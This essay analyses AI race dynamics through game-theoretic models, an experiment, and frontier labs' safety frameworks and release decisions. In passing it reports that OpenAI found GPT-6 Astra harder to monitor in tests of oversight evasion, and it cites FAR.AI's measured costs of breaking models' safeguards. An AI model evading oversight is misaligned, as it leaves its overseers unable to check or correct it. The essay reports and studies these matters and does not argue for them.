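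A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The higher the maximum capability µ, the more skill matters compared with corner-cutting. When µ is 10, a team gains little by dropping every precaution, but when µ is one half, an unskilled team that does so can beat a highly skilled team that is careful.

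In the first case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning in a rival's place is worth *s* × *e* to the team, so its expected gain is ε*se*/µ. But it already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in that case its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster, for an expected loss of ε/*n*. Teams stop lowering safety when the gain equals the loss, at *s* = µ/(*en*). Armstrong and colleagues solve two other cases in a similar way.

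| What teams know | Winner's safety level (at most 1) | Chance of disaster when µ is small |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | µ/(*en*) | 1 − µ/(*en*) |
| Only their own capability, *x* | *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1) | 1 − *n*µ/((*n* + 1)(*en* − *e* + 1)) |
| Everyone's capability, with the leader ahead by Δ | Δ/*e* | 1 − µ/(*e*(*n* + 1)) |

The formulas change once µ is large enough for some teams to choose complete safety. With µ set at 2, the full versions give these chances of disaster:

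| Teams and enmity | Nobody's capability known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

More teams and more enmity both raise the danger and, more surprisingly, so can more information. Two bitter rivals take every precaution if they know nothing about either side's abilities, but run a 42% chance of disaster if they know both. A team that knows it is weak has little to lose by cutting safety, and a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts safety to stay in front. A team that doesn't know where it stands has to worry about causing a disaster in a race it would have won anyway.

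There are exceptions in which knowing rivals' capabilities lowers the risk. With two teams, µ at 1 and enmity at one half, the chance of disaster is 56% if teams know only their own capability and 42% if they know everyone's. Extra teams can also lower the risk slightly. With µ at 4, the same enmity and teams knowing only their own capability, the chance is 4.7% for two teams and 4.0% for five, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals.

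Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI researchers in 2013 were almost completely ignorant, since nobody knew how hard the problem was. Developers now publish benchmark scores for their AI models, so they know much more about one another, and in the paper's model that usually makes matters worse. The paper's model leaves out, among other things, customers who want reliable products and governments that could impose a safety level on everybody. But it shows that teams can give up most of their safety even when they all care about avoiding disaster.

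### A disaster that cancels out

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025; first released in December 2025 as *The Suicide Region*) argues that even a terrible shared disaster would not stop the race. Two players can each deploy AGI, and whoever does so first takes everything. Let *V* be the value of the AGI, *I* the cost of deploying it, π the chance that it is safe and *D* the loss that each player suffers if it isn't. The first to deploy can expect π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*. The other gets no prize but suffers the same disaster, so it can expect −(1 − π)*D*. The advantage of deploying first is therefore π*V* − *I*, which does not depend on *D*.

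A player therefore deploys as soon as *V* exceeds *I*/π, although deployment has a positive expected value only when *V* exceeds (*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/π. Tan calls the range between these two values the suicide region. If π is 0.8 and *I* is 1, the region runs from 1.25 to about 251 when *D* is 1,000, and to about 2,501 when *D* is 10,000. A worse disaster leaves the deployment threshold unchanged and widens the range in which rational players deploy despite expecting a loss.

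A simpler example has the same logic. Two developers compete for a prize of 10, and each has an even chance of winning. There is a 20% chance that the winner's system causes a disaster, in which case each developer loses 1,000. A developer that races can expect 0.8 × 0.5 × 10 − 0.2 × 1,000, or −196. A developer that waits wins nothing, and its rival builds an equally dangerous system, so it can expect −200. Racing is better by 4. If the loss is a million, racing is still better by 4, at −199,996 compared with −200,000.

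This assumes that waiting does not change the risk. If one developer's restraint makes the other feel less hurried and the risk falls to 15%, waiting yields −150 and beats racing by 46. Even a fall from 20% to 19.6% would make the two choices equal. If the loss were a million, a fall of 0.0004 percentage points would be enough. So a larger disaster does not weaken the case for racing if restraint has no effect on the risk, but it does shrink the reduction in risk needed to make waiting the better choice.

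Tan states this assumption and uses it to explain why AGI differs from nuclear weapons. In a nuclear standoff, a side that does not strike first can expect to survive, so the more destructive a war would be, the more reason there is to wait. In Tan's race, a player who waits is as exposed to the disaster as one who deploys. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND paper by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, reaches the opposite conclusion. In its game, as Tan describes it, mutual restraint becomes stable once the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of going first. Tan attributes the difference to timing, because the RAND players choose before the race has begun, while Tan's players assume their rival is already accelerating.

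Restraint should have some effect even in Tan's own model, which assumes that the chance of a safe system rises with the time spent on safety research. That chance is 1 − exp(−λτ), where τ is the time and λ is how fast researchers learn. If ten years of research have cut the risk to 20%, another six or seven weeks would cut it to 19.6%. In the simple example, then, waiting would be worthwhile if it delayed the first deployment by about two months. Racing would be the better choice only if the rival deployed almost at once.

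The same payoffs lead to a very different result in Armstrong and colleagues' model. When a disaster means a loss of 1,000 and the prize is 10, a rival's success is nearly as good as one's own compared with disaster, and enmity comes to 10/1,010, or about 0.01. Two teams that don't know their capabilities would then take full precautions unless µ were below about 0.02. Everyone shares the disaster in this model too, but a team's own carelessness makes it more likely, so the size of the loss affects how careful the team is. One team's withdrawal can also make the others more careful. With µ at 2, enmity at 1 and nobody's capability known, the chance of disaster falls from 60% to 50% when one of five teams drops out, if the other four know and adjust.

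All this weakens Tan's claim that the size of the disaster is irrelevant, but companies might still race towards something they expect to lose by. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide their resources between speed and safety, so caution does lower the risk. Beyond a critical market size, these firms still race even though achieving AGI has negative expected value for them. They also find that splitting the same resources among more firms increases the total speed and the risk of doom, much as extra teams usually do in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

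Tan's result also shows what would persuade a developer to wait. In the simple example, a racer has a 10% chance of winning and then causing the disaster, so a fine of more than 40 on whoever causes it would make waiting better, even though a shared loss of a million did not. Nobody could collect the fine after an extinction, so Tan proposes that developers post money beforehand and forfeit it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate. Sharing the prize would also work, because a developer that gets half whether it wins or loses has no reason to hurry.

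If a developer thinks its own system is safer than its rival's, the disaster re-enters the calculation as an extra term, *D*(π_self − π_rival), that favors racing. If it puts its own risk at 19% and its rival's at 20%, a loss of 1,000 adds 10 to its incentive to go first, and a loss of a million adds 10,000. In this version of the model, the developers who fear the largest loss therefore have the strongest reason to build quickly. Two rivals can each believe their own system is safer, though at most one can be right. Tan connects this result with the unilateralist's curse, in which whoever most underestimates the harm of a step tends to take it.

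### How recklessness spreads

In evolutionary game theory, players tend to copy whatever has worked well for others. The theory therefore doesn't have to assume that they solve for an equilibrium, which few executives do before they set a release date. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) applies this approach to a race with a large final prize. Careful players always follow safety procedures, and reckless ones ignore them and move *s* times as fast. A third kind begins carefully and then copies the rival's last move. A reckless player has a probability *p* of a setback that wipes out its gains.

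When the race is short and the prize dominates, two conditions describe most of what happens. The group does better by being careful whenever *s*(1 − *p*) is below 1, because if everyone is reckless, they all finish *s* times as fast but keep their winnings only with probability 1 − *p*. Recklessness spreads by imitation whenever 3*s*(1 − *p*) is above 1. The factor of 3 is the ratio of winnings before adjusting for speed and risk. Over two meetings, one with a careful player and one with a reckless player, a reckless player wins 1.5 prizes (the whole prize in the first and half in the second), while a careful player wins only half a prize.

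Under these conditions, with a speed advantage of 1.5, the dilemma zone lies between risks of 33% and 78%. In that range, recklessness takes over even though all the players would be better off being careful. Above 78%, caution spreads on its own. Players who copy their rivals do not stop recklessness from taking over in a short race, but they and the careful players do well in a long one, where the steady gains along the way count for more than the final prize.

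Han and colleagues find that below 33%, universal recklessness is the best outcome for the group and regulation could do harm. That may be right for a product that can fail and bankrupt its maker, but it is not a sensible conclusion about extinction, because a developer that suffers a setback in the basic model loses only what it has gained. Accepting a 20% chance of losing the prize in exchange for speed may be reasonable, but that doesn't justify accepting a 20% chance of killing everyone. The thresholds reportedly hold when the racers share the setback, but the model still has no loss much larger than the prize. The model does show that a reckless minority can change an industry even if most of its members would have preferred to be careful.

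### An experiment with people

In July 2026, Fernández Domingos and Han reported how people behave in a race of this kind in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338. Each participant played a company racing against one other company. In every round, both chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them forward one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The game ran for at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The company that had gone furthest won 100 units, worth £2, and tied companies split the prize.

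Each time players chose unsafe development, they raised their own risk of a setback. Players who always chose it faced the maximum risk, which was 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group, and those who chose it half the time faced half the maximum. Only players who won or tied could suffer the setback, which took away everything they had earned in the race.

In a race of average length, two companies that always played safe would have expected 59 units each. Two that never played safe would have expected about 61 each in the group with a maximum risk of 10%, but only 27 in the 60% group and 7 in the 90% group. Some recklessness still made sense in the two riskier groups, because one unsafe step in nine was enough to beat a rival that took none. In the 90% group, that carried a risk of only 10%. Once a rival had begun taking unsafe steps, a company that stayed safe would probably lose the prize.

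The share of unsafe choices was 56% at maximum risks of both 60% and 90%, although the researchers had predicted before collecting the data that people would choose safe development more often at 90%. The share was 64% in the 10% group, which the researchers added after seeing the earlier results. Participants' general appetite for risk, measured with a choice of gambles, did not predict unsafe play, though the researchers had expected it to.

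The rival's last move was the best predictor of a participant's choice. In the main analysis, the odds of choosing unsafe development were roughly twice as high if the rival had just done so. But the researchers looked for this pattern only after their predictions had failed. In a second analysis, which allowed for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, the effect was weaker and just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.057).

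The evidence for the title's claim that falling behind drives unsafe development is even weaker. When both players had just played safe, those who were further behind were more likely to take a risk, but this effect was barely significant in one version of the analysis (*p* = 0.048) and not significant in another. When a player's own last choice had been unsafe, being ahead was, if anything, associated with taking more risk.

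This experiment did not test Tan's argument about shared disasters, because each player's risk was private. Players could not be ruined by a rival's carelessness or escape a setback by blaming the race. A private risk ought to deter people more than a shared one, so the lack of any difference between 60% and 90% is rather discouraging. However, the players were members of the public playing for about £2, and chief executives have more at stake and more time to think. If the tendency to match a rival is real, people may also match a rival's caution, as players in a stag hunt would.

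### Is racing in the racer's own interest?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum build their case on that possibility. They write mainly about governments, and they grant much of what supporters of a race believe, including that AGI may come soon and that falling behind could be disastrous. But they argue that racing is still a bad choice, even if the racer considers only its own interests.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum first lower the payoff when both sides race from 2 to 1, because a race increases several dangers at once, including a takeover by misaligned AI, deliberate misuse and a war to stop a rival from getting there first. A race also undermines safety research. Much of that research aims to detect when a system has become too dangerous, which is of little use if competition keeps the developer from stopping. And if development runs twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study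 each generation of models before the next one replaces it. Supporters of racing reply that safety research needs powerful models to study and may need them as assistants. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that better models cannot speed up treaties or laws in the same way.

Next, they question the prize. A small lead may not bring domination, and a large one would be hard to keep, since a rival could steal the model or sabotage the data centre. They therefore lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, which leaves this table:

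| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

These payoffs alone do not show that racing is a mistake, because racing is never worse for A than holding back. If B holds back, A gets 3 either way, and if B races, A gets 1 by racing and nothing by holding back. The case against racing therefore depends on a further claim, that holding back makes a rival less likely to race. Suppose B will certainly race if A does, so A gets 1 by racing. If A holds back, its expected payoff is 3 times the chance that B does too, so holding back is better if that chance is above one third. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum intend the numbers only as a ranking, so the exact threshold means little, but their argument still requires that one side's restraint make the other's at least somewhat more likely.

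The best reply is that some rivals will race whatever anyone else does. Against such a rival, most of the danger exists whether or not a country holds back, and holding back only gives up the prize. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not say what a country should do in that case. They argue that the case is unrealistic, since no rival is certain to race, and that a country can influence its rival through threats or verifiable agreements.

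In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, offered another defence of racing. He argued that a country with a comfortable lead could use part of it to work on safety and then negotiate from strength. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, object that China might go to war before the United States reached superintelligence, and that an American government might not use its lead for safety at all. The second objection is stronger, because a lead gives a country time for safety only if its government is willing to slow down while ahead. A government that had dismissed safety rules as obstacles to winning would have to change its mind just as it was winning.

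Rendall and colleagues also doubt that China is racing to superintelligence. They see neither the secrecy nor the tight control of technology that marked the nuclear arms race, and they note that the United States has allowed Nvidia to sell some powerful chips to China. This is reasonable evidence that the two governments are not in an all-out race, though a government might hide one.

The argument is much less reassuring about companies. OpenAI can see that Anthropic and Google are building stronger models. A company that held back would have to influence several rivals at once, some in another country, and it could not offer them a treaty. In this respect, the reply about a determined rival is more convincing for companies than for the governments that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum had in mind.

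But a company has less to fear from losing than a country does, because a country might be conquered, while a company that loses to another American company might only be worth much less. In the last table, the 0 for holding back while the rival races stands for domination by an enemy. If a developer expected to survive in second place and valued that outcome at 1.5, holding back would be its best choice even against a rival that was certain to race. To justify racing on these payoffs, its leaders would have to think that coming second is worse than everyone racing. They might think so if they cared more about the company than about the danger, or if they believed the winner would be much less careful than they are.

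## What has competition done to safety decisions inside the companies?

In safety frameworks published since 2023, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic explain what happens to their promises if a rival makes none. These passages are the best evidence of how competition affects safety decisions, because the companies themselves cite it as a factor. For most other decisions, such as when to release a model, outsiders have to guess the motive from the timing and from what staff tell reporters.

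### If a rival is careless

OpenAI added its passage in April 2025. In a summary, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company wrote that it "may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The full text in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is narrower, covering three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that a rival has built or released a high-risk system in one of these areas without comparable protection. It may then lower its own safeguards in that area if it announces the change, stays more protective than the rival, and judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

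These limits are real but weaker than they look. Suppose a careless rival's model creates a 2% chance of disaster in a given year, while OpenAI's model adds 0.1 percentage points with full safeguards and 0.3 with weaker ones. Weakening the safeguards would raise the total from 2.1% to 2.3%, which a company might well decide is not a meaningful increase. If five developers reasoned the same way, their weaker safeguards would together add one percentage point, half as much risk as the careless rival created. The duty to stay more protective doesn't prevent this, because it only requires each company to be safer than the careless rival, not to maintain its own earlier standard.

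Another passage in the same document may matter more in practice. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of internal safety leaders, judges whether a model's safeguards are good enough for release. Among other things, it weighs the "baseline risk from other deployments", meaning rivals' models that have reached the same level of danger and the safeguards around them. The group considers this in every such decision, and OpenAI sets no requirement to announce it. If a rival is careless, OpenAI could therefore accept weaker safeguards without anyone outside the company knowing, though there is no public evidence that this has happened.

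The update drew criticism, some of it aimed at the line about rivals. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had also stopped requiring tests of whether a model could spread disinformation. Competition can't be shown to explain that change. OpenAI's stated reason was that persuasion needs society-wide remedies and falls outside the framework's definition of severe harm.

Google DeepMind's wording is looser. In its 2025 framework, the company described some protections as recommendations to the whole industry, since they would protect society only if every relevant organisation applied them. It added that its own adoption of the framework might depend on whether others adopted something similar. The passage does not specify when that would apply or commit the company to being more careful than its least careful rival. Google published a new version, the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), in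 April 2026. According to the commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, it improved the security standard but still relied on the company's internal judgment, with little outside accountability. One reviewer for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI companies twice a year, concluded that Google DeepMind had in effect voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of the framework.

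### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic had made a stricter promise, which did not depend on what other developers did. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, defined safety levels and the protections each required. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the commitment to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if development outpaced those protections.

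Anthropic replaced it on 24 February 2026 and had revised the new version four more times by July. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to "a collective action problem". If one developer paused while others went on with weak protections, Anthropic argues, the least careful would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. The company told Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

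Anthropic names competition as the cause, but it also writes that the situation it fears, in which a careful developer pauses and a careless one overtakes it, "has not yet arisen". Anthropic gave up the pledge because it expected to have to choose whether to pause and risk being overtaken.

Parts of the rewrite had causes other than competition. Anthropic had found fixed lists of controls too rigid, and it struggled to define when a model can automate research, revising that threshold in April and again in July. These problems explain why the company now asks for a strong argument that a model is safe instead of a checklist, but they don't explain why it stopped promising to wait until it has that argument.

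The remaining pledge applies to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as those that could replace its entire research staff at competitive cost or are plausibly responsible for doubling the pace of AI progress. The last row of the table describes the situation that Anthropic's promises don't cover.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
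| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make that argument | To match or exceed their precautions, and to delay until it does |
| A competitor adopts a much better protection that Anthropic could match at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |
| A close competitor has weak precautions, or nobody can tell how good they are | No promise to delay |

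A leader that slows down only as far as its lead allows behaves like the leader in Armstrong and colleagues' model, whose safety level rises with its distance from the next team. The second promise is how a sensible player would approach a stag hunt, holding back as long as everyone else does. But one careless company anywhere in the world is enough to put Anthropic in the last row, which is where it is most likely to be in a close race.

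Even there, Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing. If it wants to go ahead with a model mainly because rivals' models are dangerous anyway, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve. It must also describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. The new policy is stricter than the old one in some other ways. Anthropic now has to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and outside reviewers must examine the report if it covers a highly capable model and has significant redactions.

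People disagree about whether Anthropic broke its word. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post from inside the company, points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned in its text that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the subject closely think Anthropic did break its word. Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause when pausing began to look like a serious disadvantage, which is mainly when such a promise is useful. Rivals and governments now have less reason to rely on the promises that remain.

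### Testing time, DeepSeek and "code red"

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days. People familiar with the tests blamed pressure to keep up with competitors, and said that some testers had less than a week with o3, a new reasoning model, compared with six months for GPT-4. A year earlier, the Washington Post had reported that OpenAI squeezed the tests of GPT-4o into about a week to meet a launch date. The launch came the day before Google's annual developer conference.

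OpenAI's explanation was that testing had become more efficient. In its April 2025 announcement, it said it could now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and had built automated tests to keep up with "this faster cadence". *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025) said the purpose was to speed up product development. Both accounts may be true, since small improvements need less new testing than large ones. However, one of the GPT-4 testers told the Financial Times that some dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. A few days of testing would have missed them unless the automated tests were already designed to look for them.

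Shorter tests before release are also less reassuring if the model is already in use inside the company. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside testing was complete only "after some period of broad internal use". It was the only company to disclose anything about that timing. The evidence for competition's role here is insiders' testimony, which is stronger than a coincidence of dates but weaker than a written policy.

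The response to DeepSeek is better documented, because Altman publicly linked the competition to OpenAI's release schedule. The Chinese company released R1, a cheap and capable reasoning model, on 20 January 2025, and within a week its app was more popular than ChatGPT in Apple's American app store. In a post on X, Altman wrote that it was "invigorating" to have a new competitor and that OpenAI would "pull up some releases".

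The effect on safety is harder to determine because Altman did not say which releases he meant. OpenAI released o3-mini on 31 January, but Altman had announced three days before R1 appeared that outside testers had finished and that the launch was about two weeks away. On 2 February the company launched deep research, a tool that browses the web and writes reports, for subscribers to its most expensive plan. It published the tool's safety report on 25 February, the day it opened the tool to cheaper plans. OpenAI might have done the same without DeepSeek.

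In early December 2025, two weeks after Google released Gemini 3, Altman declared a "code red" in a memo to staff. According to press reports, he postponed advertising, shopping and health agents, and other projects so that employees could make ChatGPT faster, more reliable and more personal. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December. Fidji Simo, who ran the company's applications, said the model had been in development for a long time and that the code red was not the reason it came out that week.

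The memo is direct evidence that a rival's product changed OpenAI's priorities within days, but the projects Altman reportedly postponed were commercial. The reports did not establish that he also moved people away from safety work or shortened tests to meet the new goal, either of which would be evidence of weaker safety.

### Astra is paused and then released

GPT-6 Astra is the most difficult case, because OpenAI first slowed down for safety and then released a model it found harder to monitor. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, the higher of the two danger levels in its framework. A model at that level can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI paused any internal work with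 Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules.

Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the models the company was preparing for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. The security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and the new monitoring systems used about a fifth as much computing power as the work they monitored. OpenAI accepted the delays and expense while rivals were about to launch models of their own, so competition did not settle every decision at the company.

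The slowdown was only partial, though. Fortune (2026) reported that in mid-August the number of experiments per researcher was the highest since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. OpenAI had also written in its framework that it expected to update the rules before any of its models reached the Critical level. On 18 August, it already had a model that might have reached that level, but it still described a broader revision as future work.

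OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement. The company first gave access to a limited set of organisations and planned to add paying ChatGPT customers within days. Only a small group of trusted testers could use the model's strongest hacking abilities. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that OpenAI acknowledged Astra was harder to monitor in tests of whether it could evade oversight, and called the decline serious. Three days later, Pachocki published his warning that no lab could responsibly keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

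The release and the essay do not directly contradict each other. Pachocki warned about scaling, or training ever more powerful models, and OpenAI had already finished training Astra. He considered Astra significantly better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. He also thought the best argument for building stronger models quickly was the need to defend against other AI. Still, he expected confidence in monitoring to become the main limit on progress, and he presumably held that view on 3 September, when OpenAI released a model that it had more trouble monitoring.

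Some circumstantial evidence suggests that competition influenced the date. Anthropic, Meta and Google all announced updates to their leading models in the same week, and OpenAI advertised Astra as better than Anthropic's best. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) described the company as striving to regain the initiative. But OpenAI gave no competitive reason for the timing and did not invoke the clause about careless rivals in either of its August announcements. Unless internal documents come out, competition is only a plausible explanation of the date.

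### The money

A delay costs more when a company has promised to buy computing power years in advance. In November 2025 Altman put OpenAI's commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years, when he expected annualised revenue of just over $20 billion by the end of that year. By February 2026 the company was giving investors a lower target of about $600 billion by 2030, and in March it closed a $122 billion funding round. Anthropic raised $30 billion in February 2026 at a $380 billion valuation. By September both companies were planning share sales that could value each at more than $1 trillion.

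Spread evenly over five years, $600 billion is about $2.3 billion a week, so if OpenAI stopped all work for two weeks, almost $5 billion of computing would sit idle. The August pause cost much less because it affected only some of the work, and OpenAI could use the machines for other things in the meantime. Still, the figure gives an idea of what a long pause would cost a company that has to keep paying for its data centres.

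Valuations of this size also assume rapid growth, so investors stand to lose a great deal if a developer falls behind. That is a good reason to expect pressure on safety decisions, but the figures don't show that any investor asked for a shorter test. Anthropic dropped the pledge to pause twelve days after closing its funding round, which looks suspicious, but it must have been working on such a long policy well before then. Developers also don't always choose the money. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model and lost the contract, as the Future of Life Institute notes.

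### Models held back and practices copied

Anthropic also kept Mythos from general release in April 2026, after it had found thousands of unknown flaws in nearly every major operating system and browser. Anthropic released Fable 5, a version with added safeguards, to the public in June, but within days the US Commerce Department ordered that version suspended on national security grounds. Restricting a release also has commercial benefits, since it advertises how powerful a model is. But Anthropic gave up general sales of its strongest product for about two months, with OpenAI close behind.

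Competitors copy precautions too. After Anthropic published its safety framework in September 2023, OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve companies with such a policy. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, sixteen companies agreed to publish one, and four more joined them later. Anthropic hopes for this kind of copying, which it calls a race to the top. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the frameworks as a foundation for rules in California, New York and the European Union. A law that applies to every developer weakens the excuse for competitor clauses, because careless rivals have to obey it too.

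Looser promises have spread in much the same way. Google DeepMind and OpenAI had conditional wording in their frameworks in 2025, and Anthropic made its pledge conditional in February 2026. The index's reviewers add Meta to the companies that have weakened their commitments to pause. This sequence does not prove that the companies copied one another, since all four face the same rivals and could have reached the same conclusion separately. *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (Axios, 2026) warns that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have anything durable to replace it.

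### Do the developers under most pressure do worst?

If competition is what weakens safety, the developers facing the most of it should have the worst practices. The *AI Safety Index* allows a rough test. Seven researchers and governance experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, with an overall score of 4.0 equal to an A. They used evidence up to 3 June 2026, so the grades do not cover the Hugging Face break-in or the August pause.

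| Developer | Overall score | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | C | D |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | C− | F |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | F | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | F | D− | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | D− | D | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F |

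If pressure means being behind, the index fits the theory well. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind average 2.3, and the other six companies average 0.75. Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts something similar for teams that know they are weak. But the leaders also have more staff to write policies and more dangerous models to cover. Companies earn points on the index for publishing, so a small company with harmless models and no published policies would score badly.

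If pressure means depending on investors, the theory fits the scores poorly. Anthropic and OpenAI need enormous amounts of outside capital, yet they rank first and second, ahead of Google and Meta, which can pay for AI out of the profits of other businesses.

A second comparison relies on tests of the models instead of company documents. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports what it would cost an attacker to get past four leading models' safeguards against helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The costs differed by more than a hundredfold. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models withstood every attack FAR.AI tried, while xAI's and Google's safeguards could be broken at low cost. This supports the index's low rating of xAI and high ratings of the top two, but Google again does worse than its finances would suggest.

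The Future of Life Institute is independent of the companies but not neutral. It organised the 2023 letter that asked for a six-month pause, and its president, Max Tegmark, was among those who commented on OpenAI's clause about rivals. A ranking also cannot show pressure that affects every company equally. Changes over time are more useful for that, and the changes in the index support the theory. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, whether or not they depend on investors, have all weakened or dropped promises to pause, and some made their new promises conditional on what competitors do.

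Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the panel, goes further, saying companies now plan to release new systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". This overstates OpenAI's policy, which permits weaker safeguards only where they would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It is closer to Anthropic's policy. Anthropic promises to admit when one of its models poses a significant risk in absolute terms, but it may still release that model, with approval from its board and trust, on the grounds that other developers' models are dangerous too.

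## Why does each developer think it had better be the one to build?

Anthropic argues that somebody will build powerful AI whatever one company decides, and that how dangerous the AI turns out to be depends on who builds it. Anthropic believes it would be more careful than whoever would lead in its absence, so it should be at the front despite the danger. This reasoning is older than any safety framework, and several frontier developers exist because of it. An Anthropic text, which the commenter kouteiheika quoted on Hacker News in order to attack it, describes the company's position as a "calculated bet" that it is better to have "safety-focused labs at the frontier" than to leave the place to others.

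The argument leaves out how joining the race affects the other developers. Suppose the current leader's system would have a 20% chance of causing a disaster, a careful newcomer's would have a 15% chance, and the newcomer has a 30% chance of taking the lead. Its entry lowers the overall risk to 18.5%. But if the added competition raises every company's risk by two percentage points, the total becomes 20.5%, and the newcomer should have stayed out. If its good example also lowers its rivals' risk by one point, the total falls to 19.8%, and joining was narrowly the right choice. These numbers are invented because nobody has measured the real ones, and small changes to them can reverse the answer.

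### How one feared company became several

In 2015 the company to fear was Google, which had bought DeepMind the year before. Altman emailed Musk that May, doubting that anyone could stop AI and suggesting that it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI", with a nonprofit holding the technology for the world. The email is a court exhibit from Musk's lawsuit, reproduced in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, Altman later recalled looking for AGI projects to fund and finding one or two, plus "the big one, DeepMind".

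Musk told the jury in April 2026 that OpenAI exists because Google's co-founder Larry Page called him a "speciesist". Musk testified that he had asked what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and Page had replied that this would be fine as long as the AI survived, according to Aaj News' *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial*. Musk wanted "the opposite of Google". He was trying to win a case, and the jury rejected his suit in May, as Tabios (2026) reported in *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*. But he was already afraid years earlier, when he warned in an email that a DeepMind victory would be "really bad news with their one mind to rule the world philosophy", as quoted in Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*.

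OpenAI's founders planned for both caution and a race. In November 2015 Altman proposed bylaws that would require the board to approve the release of any technology that might endanger humanity, according to emails that OpenAI published. When Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman wanted to raise $100 million, Musk told them to announce $1 billion to avoid sounding "hopeless relative to what Google or Facebook are spending", Fortune (2024) reported.

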